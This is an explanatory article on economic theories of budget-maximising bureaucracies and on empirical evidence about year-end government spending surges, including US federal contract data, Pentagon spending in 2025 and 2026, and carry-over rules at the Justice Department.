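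Niskanen also expected officials to spend much of their time promoting their agency's work, with help from the suppliers who profit from it. In the first example, suppose a campaign raises the value the legislature places on Q inspections from 100Q − Q² to 110Q − Q². The agency can then obtain 45 inspections and a budget of 2,925, which is 22 per cent larger than before.

Niskanen's theory requires strong assumptions. The agency must know what the legislature would pay, and the legislature must not know the agency's costs, have another supplier, or be able to order a smaller quantity. Conybeare points out in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that Niskanen's result holds only if the agency can charge the legislature the full value of every unit.

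### An agency that wants slack

In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman argues against Niskanen's theory by comparing two imaginary officials. One has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, leaving $100,000 for an office, a secretary and the official's own pay. The other has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be the second official because they care about slack, the part of the budget that the agency does not need for its work.

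Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had built a theory on this objection in 1974. *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time* (Wyckoff 1990) describes the trade-off their agency faces between slack and a larger budget. If the inspection agency can still make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, its slack is the value of its inspections minus their cost, or 80Q − 2Q². Slack is highest at 20 inspections, for which the agency collects 1,600 and needs only 800. At that point it does the efficient amount of work and keeps the whole surplus. If it expands beyond 20, its budget grows but its slack shrinks, reaching zero at Niskanen's 40 inspections.

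Niskanen accepted much of this criticism. According to *The synergy of practice and theory* (2013), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, he was troubled that in the most common case the agency in his model produced too much but never wasted anything. In *Bureaucrats and Politicians* (1975), he revised the theory so that officials benefit from both output and slack.

The agency loses any slack still unspent when the funds expire, so before the deadline it spends its spare 800 on extra staff, better offices or equipment it may want later, and returns nothing to the legislature. Only part of this spending will show up as a year-end surge, because an agency pays surplus staff all year.

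Expiry may even lead to a larger budget. Suppose an agency wants both slack and size, and maximizes the sum of its budget and its slack. In the example, it carries out 30 inspections with a budget of 2,100 and slack of 600. If the deadline forces it to spend its slack on things only half as useful to it, it does best to expand to 35 inspections, which raises its budget to 2,275 and cuts its slack to 350. The legislature gains nothing from the change because it pays the full value of the inspections either way.

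Wyckoff predicts that agencies will favour slack over size as a country grows richer. Slack is a small part of most budgets, so a legislature will tolerate a given percentage increase in slack more easily than the same percentage increase in the whole budget. He suggests that raising the salaries of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by 10 per cent would be much easier than raising the Pentagon's budget by 10 per cent. His argument applies to agencies without close substitutes. It also assumes that officials do not come to care more about size as their agencies grow, which is hard to check.

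### What happens if the legislature refuses

Niskanen's agency can demand such a large budget because the legislature's only alternative is to have no service. The reversion level is the budget that applies when the two sides fail to agree. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how this level affects a vote on a single proposal that nobody can amend.

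Suppose a legislature's ideal budget for an agency is 100, and it dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the reversion level is 0, rejecting a proposal leaves the legislature 100 away from its ideal. It will therefore accept anything up to 200, which is no further away. If the reversion level is 80, it will accept only up to 120. When the reversion level is below 100, a proposer who wants the largest possible budget can get 200 minus that level. When it is above 100, the proposer does best to let it stand.

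The result holds even if losses are not symmetrical. Romer and Rosenthal prove that when the reversion level is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces, and may increase, the budget a proposer can get approved. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, even if a much cheaper bridge would suit all of them better.

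In the inspection example, if the legislature could reject the agency's offer and still get 10 inspections at their cost of 300, it would gain 600 by doing so. The agency could then obtain at most 30 inspections, for 1,500, instead of 40 for 2,400.

Romer and Rosenthal apply this reasoning, more tentatively, to zero-base budgeting, a reform that requires agencies to regularly justify their whole budget from zero. Its supporters hoped to eliminate outdated programmes, but the threat of a zero budget helps an agency if a majority could not bear to see its programme close. A funding gap that shuts an agency down can likewise strengthen an agency that writes its own budget proposal, especially if the public would find its closure intolerable.

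The effect of a zero reversion level depends on who proposes the budget. It strengthens the legislature when the legislature writes the budget and the agency can only accept it or close. This also requires that the agency would actually close without an approved budget, but some governments have kept spending without one.

Oregon's school districts are a good test of the theory because their boards put budgets to a public vote. Without voters' approval, a district could levy only an amount based on its finances in 1916, which was often little or nothing. In 1987 the state introduced a "safety net" that let a district keep at least the previous year's spending, in cash terms, if voters rejected its budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, find that the change sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a low reversion level.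 This strongly supports the theory where voters face a single proposal, but it is weaker evidence about legislatures, which can usually write their own proposals.

### Legislatures that set the terms

Congressional committees write the spending bills and can consider many possible budgets before choosing one. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, keep Niskanen's agency and its secret costs but let a committee decide how to bargain. Because the committee does not know how costs change with quantity, it offers a flat price per unit. Their example is close-support aircraft. A committee had a price for each type, such as $4.6 million for a Harrier, and could order as many as it liked.

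Suppose the committee announces how many inspections it would order at each price. The agency then quotes 50, the price that brings in the most money. The committee orders 25 inspections for 1,250, and the legislature still gains 625.

The committee does better if it reveals nothing and first asks the agency how many inspections it could deliver at each possible price. An agency that wants the largest budget will answer honestly. At a price of 40, for instance, it can afford to deliver 20 inspections, and promising fewer would only reduce its budget. The committee uses these answers to order 20 inspections for 800, and the legislature keeps the entire surplus.

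Miller and Moe note that an agency seeking slack would bargain like a private contractor seeking profit. The table applies their formulas to the inspection example and adds the take-it-or-leave-it offers.

| Agency seeks | Bargaining terms | Inspections | Budget | Lowest cost | Slack | Legislature's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Agency makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
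| Budget | Committee reveals what it would pay | 25 | 1,250 | 1,125 | 125 | 625 |
| Budget | Committee conceals what it would pay | 20 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Slack | Agency makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Slack | Committee reveals what it would pay | 13.3 | 978 | 444 | 533 | 178 |
| Slack | Committee conceals what it would pay | 13.3 | 622 | 444 | 178 | 533 |

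The legislature's gain depends heavily on the bargaining terms, whichever kind of agency it faces. In the two cases where the agency makes the offer, the legislature gains nothing, and a deadline for spending the money would not change that. The table also shows why Miller and Moe doubt that contracting out would cure oversized agencies. A contractor bargains like the slack-seeking agency, so on either of the committee's terms it does less work and leaves the legislature a smaller gain than a budget-seeking agency would.

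Niskanen answered the objection that committees write the bills by arguing that a committee tends to attract members who especially value the service it oversees, and that the full legislature can then only accept or reject their bill. Miller and Moe agree that this can restore his result. If the committee's members are keen enough and the swing voters in the legislature have average demand for inspections, output is again 40. But if the swing voters account for only 15 per cent of total demand, instead of a third, output falls to 12.5, well below the efficient level, so even a budget-seeking agency allied with a keen committee can end up with too little money.

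A legislature that votes on budgets in public every year has difficulty concealing what it would pay. Miller and Moe accept that agencies learn from past votes, and that a sympathetic committee member may leak what the committee would pay. They think the flat price is a more reliable defence because it works without secrecy. *The sponsor strikes back* offers another option, in which the legislature publicly commits to wanting less of the service.

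Miller and Moe, like Romer and Rosenthal, oppose zero-base budgeting, but for a different reason. They argue that it makes legislators state what they want, which helps agencies work out how much the legislators would pay.

### Officials who prefer small agencies

The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy (2019), in *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, says early theories of bureaucracy assumed a "woefully uninformed legislature". His own bureau-shaping theory also questions whether senior officials want larger budgets. The officials with the most influence over an agency's budget often have the least to gain from increasing it. Growth brings promotions and job security mainly to junior staff, while senior officials have to lobby for it and then manage a larger organization in which more can go wrong. They would rather do interesting policy work in a small office close to ministers.

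Whether officials gain from a larger budget also depends on what the money is for. They may benefit from money for their own offices and staff, but they gain little from money they pay out as pensions or pass on to other public bodies. Officials who mainly distribute money in these ways would have little personal reason to rush out grants before a deadline, although ministers might press them to do so.

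Bureau-shaping predicts that senior officials will support moving routine work to separate agencies or contractors. From 1988, Britain's Next Steps reforms moved much of the government's operational work into executive agencies. The reforms fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that ministers wanted them. The theory only partly explains New Zealand's public service reforms. It applies best where senior officials can separate policy work from routine operations and have enough influence to reorganize their departments. It seems less likely to hold in an army, where commanders' standing depends on the forces they lead.

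### Do officials maximize budgets?

Government may have grown because voters wanted more public services, so its growth does not settle whether agencies seek larger budgets. In *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, Kiewiet recalls that many early observers saw growth as a welcome result of rising affluence and the desire for social progress. The chapter appeared in André Blais and Stéphane Dion's edited volume of appraisals and evidence, *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (1991).

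Niskanen's theory predicts that demand for public services will look elastic, meaning that total spending on a service rises when the service becomes cheaper to provide. For example, if the inspection agency's costs fall from 20Q + Q² to 10Q + Q², it expands from 40 inspections to 45 and its budget rises from 2,400 to 2,475. *Budget maximizing governmental agencies* (1981) checked this prediction, and a related one about the demand for public employees, against existing research and found that neither held up.

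This result is evidence against the model as a whole, but it doesn't identify which part is wrong. Officials might want the largest possible budget but lack the power to get it, as Miller and Moe's analysis would suggest, so determining what they want requires other evidence.

In surveys, senior American federal officials tended to favour less government spending than the general public did, even on matters their own departments handled. However, their answers had no consequences for them, and officials who favour restraint in general may still ask for more for their own agency. *Altruism, accountability, and transparency* (2006) argues that many heads of US state agencies consider the interests of government and society as a whole when they seek funds. It adds that most empirical tests since 1971 have found that Niskanen's theory has limited validity. In a 1996 reassessment, Niskanen concluded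 that the general framework of his book was clearly incomplete.

Niskanen lists salary first among the rewards that rise with an agency's budget, but his 1968 article gives no data on pay. The link is absent at the top of the American government, where the law sets the same salary for the secretaries of Defense and the Interior, although the Defense Department's budget is many times larger. A link could still exist lower down, where a growing agency may create more senior posts and promote people faster.

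Niskanen proposed reversing any link between senior officials' pay and their agency's budget. The best-paid 5 per cent of staff would earn more when the agency delivered a given output on a smaller budget. This would give them a reason to reveal low costs, much like the bonus for unspent money that Khalil and colleagues suggest. The scheme would require a reliable measure of output, since officials could otherwise raise their own pay by cutting the service.

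## Spending data: how large the year-end surge is and what it buys

Most government spending cannot rise sharply before a deadline. In Liebman and Mahoney's study of the American federal budget, 65 per cent went on permanent programmes and interest, which have no annual deadline. Another 13 per cent paid federal employees, and hiring is a poor way to use up leftover money because a new employee also costs money in later years. Agencies have the most freedom over timing when they contract with private suppliers for goods and services. These contracts came to $538 billion in 2009, or 15 per cent of federal spending, and the government records the date of each one.

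GAO reported in 1980 and 1985 that agencies spent somewhat more in the last quarter of the year than in the others. When it looked again in 1998, too few agencies had filed the quarterly figures it needed, but it concluded that better planning and more competition had made year-end spending less of a concern. *Curbing the Surge in Year-End Federal Government Spending* (Fichtner and Michel 2016) says that GAO found only one inspector general report, out of more than 3,200, that linked poor contracting to heavy year-end spending.

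### The size of the American surge

Liebman and Mahoney counted nearly every unclassified federal contract from fiscal years 2004 to 2009, 14.6 million in all, worth $2.6 trillion. At an even pace, agencies would have committed 1.9 per cent of each year's total every week. They committed 8.7 per cent in the last week, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks, and 16.5 per cent in the last month. The surge appeared every year, with the last week's share ranging from 6.5 to 11.5 per cent, so GAO was too optimistic in 1998.

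The surge is smaller when measured by number of contracts rather than by spending. Agencies signed 3.5 per cent of contracts in the last week of the year, so the average contract signed then was about two and a half times as large as the average for the year. Contracts of at least $1 million are only 0.7 per cent of all contracts but 78 per cent of spending, so the size of the surge depends heavily on when agencies sign a fairly small number of large contracts.

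| Agency | Share of contract spending in last month | Share in last week |
|---|---|---|
| State | 34.9% | 20.4% |
| Small Business Administration | 31.9% | 16.3% |
| Health and Human Services | 25.5% | 12.2% |
| NASA | 16.9% | 11.0% |
| Defense | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Agriculture | 17.0% | 6.2% |
| Energy | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Transportation | 17.6% | 3.6% |
| All agencies | 16.5% | 8.7% |

Even the Transportation Department committed almost twice as much in the last week as it would have at a steady pace. Defense accounts for 70 per cent of the money, so it largely determines the average.

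Fichtner and Michel followed the same records up to 2015 and found that the State Department again committed 34.9 per cent of its contract money in September of that year. The Department of Housing and Urban Development's September share varied far more, rising from 12.2 per cent in 2014 to 32.6 per cent in 2015. Saving for emergencies would produce swings like these, but the State Department's pattern is harder to explain that way because it would need to have had a large reserve left over almost every September. Fichtner and Michel say nobody has studied the reasons and suggest that GAO or the department's inspector general should.

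Some of the clearest evidence of a rush comes from the last few hours of the year. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that every 30 September at 9 p.m. Pacific time, when the fiscal year had just ended in the East, a colleague there called to ask whether the western office could use some money in its remaining three hours. Contract records fit this account. On the last day of the year, spending through contracts under $100,000 is 75 per cent higher in the Pacific time zone than in the Eastern, after adjusting for how much each zone normally spends. The difference does not appear in larger contracts, which attract more oversight, or in small ones signed earlier in the last week. It is hard to think of a reason other than the deadline for the time zone to matter.

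Suppliers know about the rush. A Defense Department employee described merchants "camped outside contracting offices on September 30th" in case money came through for their contracts. In September 2024, Hewlett-Packard urged its sales staff to take advantage of the week in which 8.7 per cent of federal spending would occur. That figure is Liebman and Mahoney's and applies only to contract spending.

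Congress contributes to the surge by passing budgets late. Between 2000 and 2009 it never finished all the annual appropriations on time, which left agencies unable to plan purchases with confidence until the budgets passed. Liebman and Mahoney estimate that a ten-week delay, roughly the average, adds about one percentage point to the last week's share of the year's spending. Most of the surge would therefore remain even if Congress passed budgets on time.

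### What agencies buy in the last week

| Type of purchase | Share of the year's spending in last week |
|---|---|
| Construction of buildings and other structures | 28.6% |
| Maintenance and repair of buildings | 20.1% |
| Furniture | 18.4% |
| Computer equipment | 14.9% |
| Computing and telecommunications services | 12.3% |
| Professional and administrative services | 9.9% |
| Research and development | 5.3% |
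| Guided missiles | 3.5% |
| Aircraft and airframes | 2.9% |
| Medical services | 1.7% |
| Fuels and lubricants | 0.7% |

An agency can repair a roof or replace its desks in almost any month, and it can usually claim that the work meets a need of the current year, as the bona fide needs rule requires. Buying fuel for the coming year would plainly break that rule, as the petrol order did in 1921. Spending on weapons shows little surge because they take years to plan and Congress gives the armed forces longer to commit the money.

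New construction made up about 17 per cent of what agencies committed in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 5 per cent of contract spending over the whole year. Furniture, which newspapers tend to write about, made up less than 1 per cent of the last week's commitments. An investigator looking for bad purchases in late September would therefore have more to find in building contracts than in furniture orders.

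### Surges in other places, and their cause

Britain's surge comes in March, the last month of its fiscal year. *Putting it off for later* reports final-month capital spending at 1.91 times the monthly average in the United Kingdom and 3.06 times in Northern Ireland. Total spending rises much less. According to a 2009 study that Fichtner and Michel cite, British central government spends 9.5 per cent of its funds in the last month, compared with 8.3 per cent at an even pace. As in the United States, the surge is concentrated in purchases that officials can bring forward or delay.

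Missouri's state auditor found that several agencies spent more than a quarter of their general revenue money in the last two months of each fiscal year between 2009 and 2011. At an even pace, they would have spent a sixth. The auditor also found agencies paying bills early and building up stock that they were slow to use.

None of these comparisons proves that the deadline causes the surge. In a country with one fiscal year, the deadline always falls in the same season, so something else about March or September could be responsible. *December Fever in Public Finance* (Eichenauer 2020) addresses this problem by comparing countries whose fiscal years end on different dates. It uses daily data on the discretionary contributions of 27 rich countries to the World Bank from 2002 to 2013. Contributions rise at the end of each country's own fiscal year. If the season were the cause, they would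 tend to rise at the same time of year across countries.

The rise is smaller in countries with better administration. Eichenauer also finds that an unexpected increase in demand for funds during the year reduces year-end spending, which theories of emergency saving had assumed without evidence. The result addresses part of Baumann's criticism by suggesting that governments hold money back for surprises, but it doesn't show how much of the surge comes from such reserves rather than from delay. Paying a contribution to an international bank is also simpler than buying a building, so these payments are weak evidence of what happens when a small contracting office has to handle hundreds of orders at once.

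Budget scholar Fred Thompson has called it an urban legend that agencies spend everything for fear of a smaller budget later. He points out that the next year's budget is supposed to be law before the current year's books close, so a September balance would come too late to influence it. Fichtner and Michel reply that Congress rarely keeps to that timetable.

Direct evidence also shows that underspending can cost an agency money. *A Critical Look at “Use or Lose”* (Candreva 2020) cites the report that accompanied the 2019 defence budget, in which Congress cut $1.09 billion from operating accounts because the department had underspent in the past and another $263 million because Congress expected it to underspend again. Those cuts were well under 1 per cent of the money in such accounts, so the ratchet effect here is real but weak. Officials who have heard of such cuts may still avoid underspending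 in case the next one is larger.

### The Pentagon in September 2025 and September 2026

In September 2025 the Pentagon committed $93.4 billion through contracts and grants, more than any federal agency had committed in a month since at least 2008. It committed $50.1 billion of this in the last five working days. The figures come from Open the Books' *Pentagon Should Focus on Defense Priorities, not Lavish Dinners*. The group has campaigned against September spending for years, and The Fiscal Times' *The Pentagon’s $93 Billion ‘Use It or Lose It’ September* (2026) notes that it is a conservative watchdog.

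The record probably reflects a larger budget more than a change in behaviour. The Pentagon's contracts for the whole fiscal year totalled $521 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). The September total is about 18 per cent of that, and would be slightly lower without the grants. The last five working days account for just under 10 per cent. Liebman and Mahoney found similar shares for the department, 16.0 per cent in the last month and 8.6 per cent in the last week.

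Open the Books lists a $98,329 grand piano, $2 million of king crab and $6.9 million of lobster tail among the Pentagon's purchases in September 2025. The seafood made up about a hundredth of one per cent of the month's spending, and the Pentagon bought even more lobster tail in March, May, June and October. Furniture is better evidence of a year-end surge. The department has spent an average of $257.6 million on it each September since 2008, compared with $38.8 million in other months. But the $225.6 million it spent on furniture in September 2025 was still only a quarter of one per cent of the month's total. Information technology and telecommunications cost $5.9 billion, and most of the rest went on less publicised purchases.

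Some of the September spending may also have come from money that was not about to expire. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* reports that the Pentagon began the next fiscal year with $382.4 billion in unexpired appropriations that it had not obligated. Contract totals do not separate this longer-lasting money from funds that would have lapsed at the end of the fiscal year.

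Civilian agencies also had a large surge, committing $103.6 billion of their $277.2 billion, or 37 per cent, in the final quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2025). An unusually weak third quarter, when the administration was cancelling contracts, raised that share. If third-quarter spending had matched its 2024 level, the final quarter's share would still have been about 35 per cent.

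A full count of contract spending for September 2026 probably won't be available until January 2027, because the Pentagon publishes its contract data 90 days late for security reasons. Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026) quotes a projection that federal contracts for the year passed $1 trillion for the first time, up from $808 billion the year before.

Part of the 2026 rush is already visible, and expiring funds did not cause it. The 2025 reconciliation law, a tax and spending act that Congress passed outside the annual appropriations, gave the Pentagon $156 billion, most of which remains available until September 2029, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported in February. But an older deficit law imposed an automatic cut of 8.3 per cent, called a sequester, on whatever the department had not obligated by 1 October 2026.

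In July 2026 senators complained that more than $75 billion was still unspent. Roll Call's *DOD spent record fiscal 2026 funds at breakneck pace in final weeks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had obligated some 90 per cent of the $156 billion by the end of September, which means it committed about $60 billion in little more than two months. If $15.6 billion was left, the sequester would take about $1.3 billion of it. Committing the other $60 billion in time avoided a further cut of about $5 billion.

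The threat of losing one dollar in twelve therefore seems to have been enough to cause a rush, although it was not the only pressure. The department had been planning since at least February to spend the money early where it could do so "without sacrificing effectiveness". A defence official told Breaking Defense that by June the department's programme offices were struggling to sign contracts quickly while keeping prices fair and oversight adequate. As the work is delivered, it will become clearer whether they succeeded.

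A smaller fund, $400 million that Congress had appropriated to buy American weapons for Ukraine, followed the more familiar pattern of a year-end surge. Supporters complained for months that the money was being released too slowly. Roll Call reports that the Pentagon committed the last $93 million, nearly a quarter of the total, in the final week of the fiscal year. The deadline may have helped Congress by forcing officials to commit money they had been slow to release.

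### Are late purchases worse?

The timing of a contract does not show whether the government needed what it bought. To test for a fall in quality, Liebman and Mahoney used the IT Dashboard, a public website where federal agencies report the progress of their largest computer projects. After excluding two projects so large that they would have dominated the results, they had usable ratings from March 2010 for 686 projects with planned spending of $130 billion.

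Each project has an overall rating from 0 to 10, based on how close costs are to plan, how late the work is, and the agency's chief information officer's judgement of the risk that the project will fail to meet its goals. The overall rating is the average of these three scores, or the officer's score if that is lower. Liebman and Mahoney dated each project by its first contract, reasoning that an agency settles the main design at the start.

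Projects begun in the last week of a fiscal year had much lower ratings. Projects rated below 4 accounted for 48.7 per cent of the money in that group, compared with 8.6 per cent for projects begun in the rest of the year. The odds of a lower rating were between 2.2 and 5.6 times as high for last-week spending, depending on whether the calculation allowed for differences in year, agency and type of project.

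A few very large projects account for much of that gap. The proportions in the data imply that only ten of the 94 last-week projects in the main analysis had a rating below 4, but those ten accounted for almost half of the money. When every project counts equally, the odds of a lower rating are about 1.8 times as high in the last week, a difference that is still unlikely to be due to chance. Among projects smaller than the median of $62 million, the estimate is similar but too imprecise to rule out no effect. The safest reading is that late projects tend to be somewhat worse and that a few large ones went very badly.

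Liebman and Mahoney checked several other explanations for the drop in ratings. One was that the least competent contracting offices leave everything until September, which would mean the deadline was not the cause. To test this, they compared early and late projects from the same office. The drop was about the same size as before, though they could identify the office for only 38 per cent of the spending.

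Chief information officers might also rate a project lower because it began in September, on the assumption that projects started in the year-end rush are worse. If so, the drop in ratings should be larger among officers who had been at the agency long enough to remember when the project started. The drop was similar for officers with more and less than three years at the agency. This is evidence against such bias, but it is not conclusive, since a newcomer can still look up when a project began.

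The website also listed only active projects, and agencies may already have cancelled the worst year-end projects and finished the best earlier ones. Liebman and Mahoney think these gaps hide part of the drop in quality.

The main weakness is that the whole result comes from chief information officers' judgements. The ratings for cost and punctuality show no clear difference between last-week projects and others, while the odds of a higher score from the officer are only one-sixth as large for last-week projects. Liebman and Mahoney point out that managers can reset a target after missing it, which makes the two numerical ratings less useful. Officers also have reasons to be careful, because contractors complain about unfairly low scores and a high score is embarrassing if the project later fails. These are fair reasons to trust the officers, but the best evidence that year-end spending is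 of low quality is still the opinions of a few dozen officials about one kind of purchase.

The contracts give some support to the idea that agencies are short of time. Across all 14.6 million contracts, agencies opened about as much work to competition in the last week as at other times, but the share of spending on competitions that attracted only one bid rose by 1.7 percentage points, from 20 percent. Contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs became 3.2 points less common, perhaps because they often need extra approvals that are hard to get in late September. Contracts that pay by the hour, which officials can use when they have no time to specify the work exactly, became 0.4 points more common.

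These changes are small, and they give little support, at least in the United States, to Klymak and Baumann's idea that departments switch from competition to negotiation as the deadline approaches. Having few bidders could still raise prices, but the records do not show what the missing bidders would have charged.

### Buying next year's supplies

A late purchase is not necessarily bad if the agency would have had to make it anyway. Balakrishnan, Soderstrom and West (2007), in *Spending Patterns with Lapsing Budgets*, examined five years of accounts from 31 US Army hospitals. They found that administrators bought extra medicines and other supplies towards the end of the fiscal year, then bought less at the start of the next while they used up the stock.

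Departments in these hospitals spent an average of $7.7 million in September, the last month of the fiscal year, according to a University of Iowa press release on Newswise. They spent only $5.3 million in October and $5.6 million in November, and between $6.1 million and $6.9 million in each of the other months. If a typical month is $6.5 million, September was about $1.2 million above that level, while October and November were below it by a combined $2.1 million or so. Because the drop is larger than the September rise, Balakrishnan and colleagues infer that managers start each year by building a reserve, which they spend as they become surer of what the year will bring.

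This supports the theory of emergency saving, but it undermines Liebman and Mahoney's assumption that agencies have no unofficial carry-over. The hospitals used expiring spending authority to buy medicines and store them, so they lost much less at the deadline than their accounts would suggest.

The managers bought supplies to use later, not luxuries such as furniture or computers. Balakrishnan says they "eat off what they've stored". The study did not establish whether this was efficient. Stock takes up space, and some medicines will expire before a patient needs them. Not every agency can stockpile, because most of what a consulting contract or a research grant buys cannot be stored.

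### Emergency money in a war

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Commander's Emergency Response Program gave American officers money for local reconstruction. Lee and Kendall (2019), in *Use It or Lose It: The Political Economy of Counterinsurgency Strategy*, studied when officers in Iraq spent it and what happened afterwards. The officers' spending is a demanding test of the theory because soldiers in a war zone have more pressing concerns than the fiscal year.

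Lee and Kendall found heavy spending in the last quarter of the fiscal year. Officers who expected their superiors to judge them by how much they spent had a reason to hand out money indiscriminately. Lee and Kendall also found that indiscriminate spending in the last quarter was associated with increases in insurgent violence. They attribute this to some of the money reaching the insurgents.

If they are right, the spending was worse than ordinary waste, because it did harm instead of merely being worth less than it cost. But a correlation alone doesn't show that the money caused the violence. Commanders may have spent most where they already expected trouble, and violence would then have risen there even without the money.

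Lee and Kendall also sent a survey to more than 31,000 officers who had served in either country. They received 1,206 replies, fewer than 4 per cent. Some respondents praised the programme for reducing violence and improving communities, while others said it encouraged fraud and put soldiers at unnecessary risk. With so few replies, the survey is more useful for understanding how the programme could go wrong than for estimating how often it did.

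### When is late spending wasteful?

Michael McPherson surveyed Defense Department financial and contracting staff for a master's project in 2007, and Fichtner and Michel report that 95 per cent of respondents saw a problem with year-end spending. That figure does not show how much they thought the department spent on things it did not need, since staff could also object to the long hours or the paperwork.

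Candreva, a former Navy supply officer who teaches budgeting at the Naval Postgraduate School, accepts that the surge exists but objects to treating it as proof of waste. Researchers usually record spending when an agency signs a contract, but the agency may receive the goods or services much later, and evenly. For example, a twelve-month cleaning contract signed in September creates a spike in that month's figures, even though the cleaning is spread over the following year.

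This objection is a good reason not to judge an agency by its September total, and Liebman and Mahoney agree that a surge does not by itself imply bad results. But it does not explain why late computer projects get lower ratings, because a poor project is no better when its benefits are spread over several years.

Candreva responds to that finding by arguing that competent managers leave the least important purchases until last, and that these may still be worth having. Candreva cites Robert Behn of Harvard, who described a city that used leftover money to buy tyres for its vehicles. Behn argued that buying them all at once was less wasteful than buying them steadily through the year.

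The tyres are a fair example, but they fit the computer projects less well, because the chief information officers were judging how likely a project was to achieve its own goals. A low-priority project can be simple and well run, so priorities alone would explain the low ratings only if agencies also tended to put their riskiest projects last. The ratings also limit what Liebman and Mahoney can conclude, because a rating of how well an agency runs a project does not show whether the agency needed it.

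Candreva also thinks the pressure to spend comes from inside the agency, which economists usually model as a single actor dealing with Congress. In the Navy, ships, squadrons, bases and recruiting offices place the everyday orders, and each answers to a superior who answers to another, through as many as seven layers. A manager may worry far less about next year's appropriation from Congress than about explaining an unspent balance to the officer one level up. Senior staff compare spending with monthly targets, and during the year they can move money from a programme that is spending slowly to one that is spending faster.

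Congress adds to the pressure to spend by requiring regular reports on unspent defence money, but it also tries to limit the surge. Candreva notes that defence appropriation acts typically require the department to obligate 80 per cent of the money before the last two months of the year. At an even pace, the department would have obligated 83 per cent by then, so the rule allows only a modest year-end rise across its accounts as a whole.

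The pressure to use everything leads agencies to commit nearly all their funds. Between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, the active armed forces and defence-wide agencies had an average of $200.5 billion a year for operations and maintenance, which includes training, fuel and repairs. They obligated 99.6 per cent of it by the deadline, so their direct loss from expiry was only the remaining 0.4 per cent, or about $800 million a year.

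More of the money goes unused after the deadline. The Navy had obligated 99.3 per cent of the appropriations that expired in 2010, but when the accounts closed five years later the figure had fallen to 97.3 per cent. The next two years' appropriations followed nearly the same path, ending at 97.2 and 97.1 per cent. The Navy had to deobligate money because some contracts cost less than it had set aside and some ships cancelled orders for spare parts after finding another way to make a repair. If the other services lose a similar 2 per cent after the deadline, Candreva calculates, the department never uses about $4 billion a year, five times the balance it reports on 30 September.

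Candreva suggests that these later reductions, or deobligations, might measure waste better than the surge itself, because an official in a hurry is likely to set aside too much or order something unnecessary. But a contract signed in March can also come in under its estimate. Deobligations would be evidence that year-end spending is more wasteful only if they were more common among contracts signed in September, and the Navy's yearly totals do not separate contracts by month.

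## What happens when agencies may carry money over

Unlike the Navy, the US Justice Department can reuse the money left over when a contract turns out, after the deadline, to cost less than expected. A law of October 1991 lets the department move unspent balances into its Working Capital Fund, a revolving fund for services that its offices share. The U.S. Code (2011) allows the transfer until the expired account closes, at the end of the fifth fiscal year after the one the money was for. The department may then spend the money on capital equipment, computer systems for law enforcement and litigation, and its own financial systems.

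Liebman and Mahoney say the authority is limited to 4 per cent of the department's annual revenue. In the statute, as reproduced in Chan Robles' *US Laws, Statutes & Codes On-Line*, the 4 per cent applies to the fund's own income. A separate sentence, beginning "In addition", covers transfers of unspent appropriations, so the ceiling probably does not apply to them. Between 1994 and 2006 the department carried over $1.8 billion, or about $140 million a year.

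### The Justice Department's missing surge

Liebman and Mahoney compared the timing of the department's contracts with that of other agencies' contracts between 2004 and 2009.

| Share of the year's contract spending in the last week | Information technology | Everything else | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 3.4% | 9.3% | −5.9 points |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% | +3.6 points |

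Other agencies buy IT later in the year than they buy most things, while Justice buys it earlier. If Justice had followed the usual pattern, 12.9 per cent of its IT spending would have fallen in the last week of the fiscal year. The actual share was 9.5 percentage points lower, and Liebman and Mahoney attribute the gap to Justice's ability to carry money over. Their method accounts for habits that affect all of Justice's purchases and for anything that leads agencies in general to buy IT in September.

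With thousands of contracts in the data, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. A bigger worry is that only the Justice Department had this rule, so anything else unusual about the way it buys computers could produce the same result. The contract data begin twelve years after the authority did, so they cannot be used to check whether the department's IT spending surged before 1992. Justice also obtained the authority as a special arrangement, and a department that wants a long-term computer fund may already plan such purchases better than most.

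The 9.3 per cent shows that the department's other spending surged slightly more than other agencies' did, even though the statute lets it transfer unspent appropriations for those purposes too. An office's unspent money goes to a department-wide fund, used mostly for equipment and computers, so the office has little reason to save. The evidence therefore suggests that spending from a fund without a deadline is smoother, but it gives much less support to the idea that offices will save more if their department may keep the money.

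There is far less evidence on quality. At other agencies, IT projects begun in the last week were rated 1.9 points lower on the ten-point scale than projects begun earlier. Only one of Justice's 15 rated projects began in the last week, and it had the highest rating, 1.6 points above the average for the 15. Liebman and Mahoney calculate that such a result would be very unlikely if carry-over had no effect, but they urge caution, and one good project cannot show that a rule improves projects in general.

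Later data also cast doubt on the year-end drop in quality that carry-over is supposed to fix. Fichtner and Albanese (2018), in *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste*, examined 208 federal IT projects from fiscal years 2014 to 2017. Agency chief information officers rated the 57 projects that began in September 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.90 for the others. September projects were also no more prone to delays or cost overruns.

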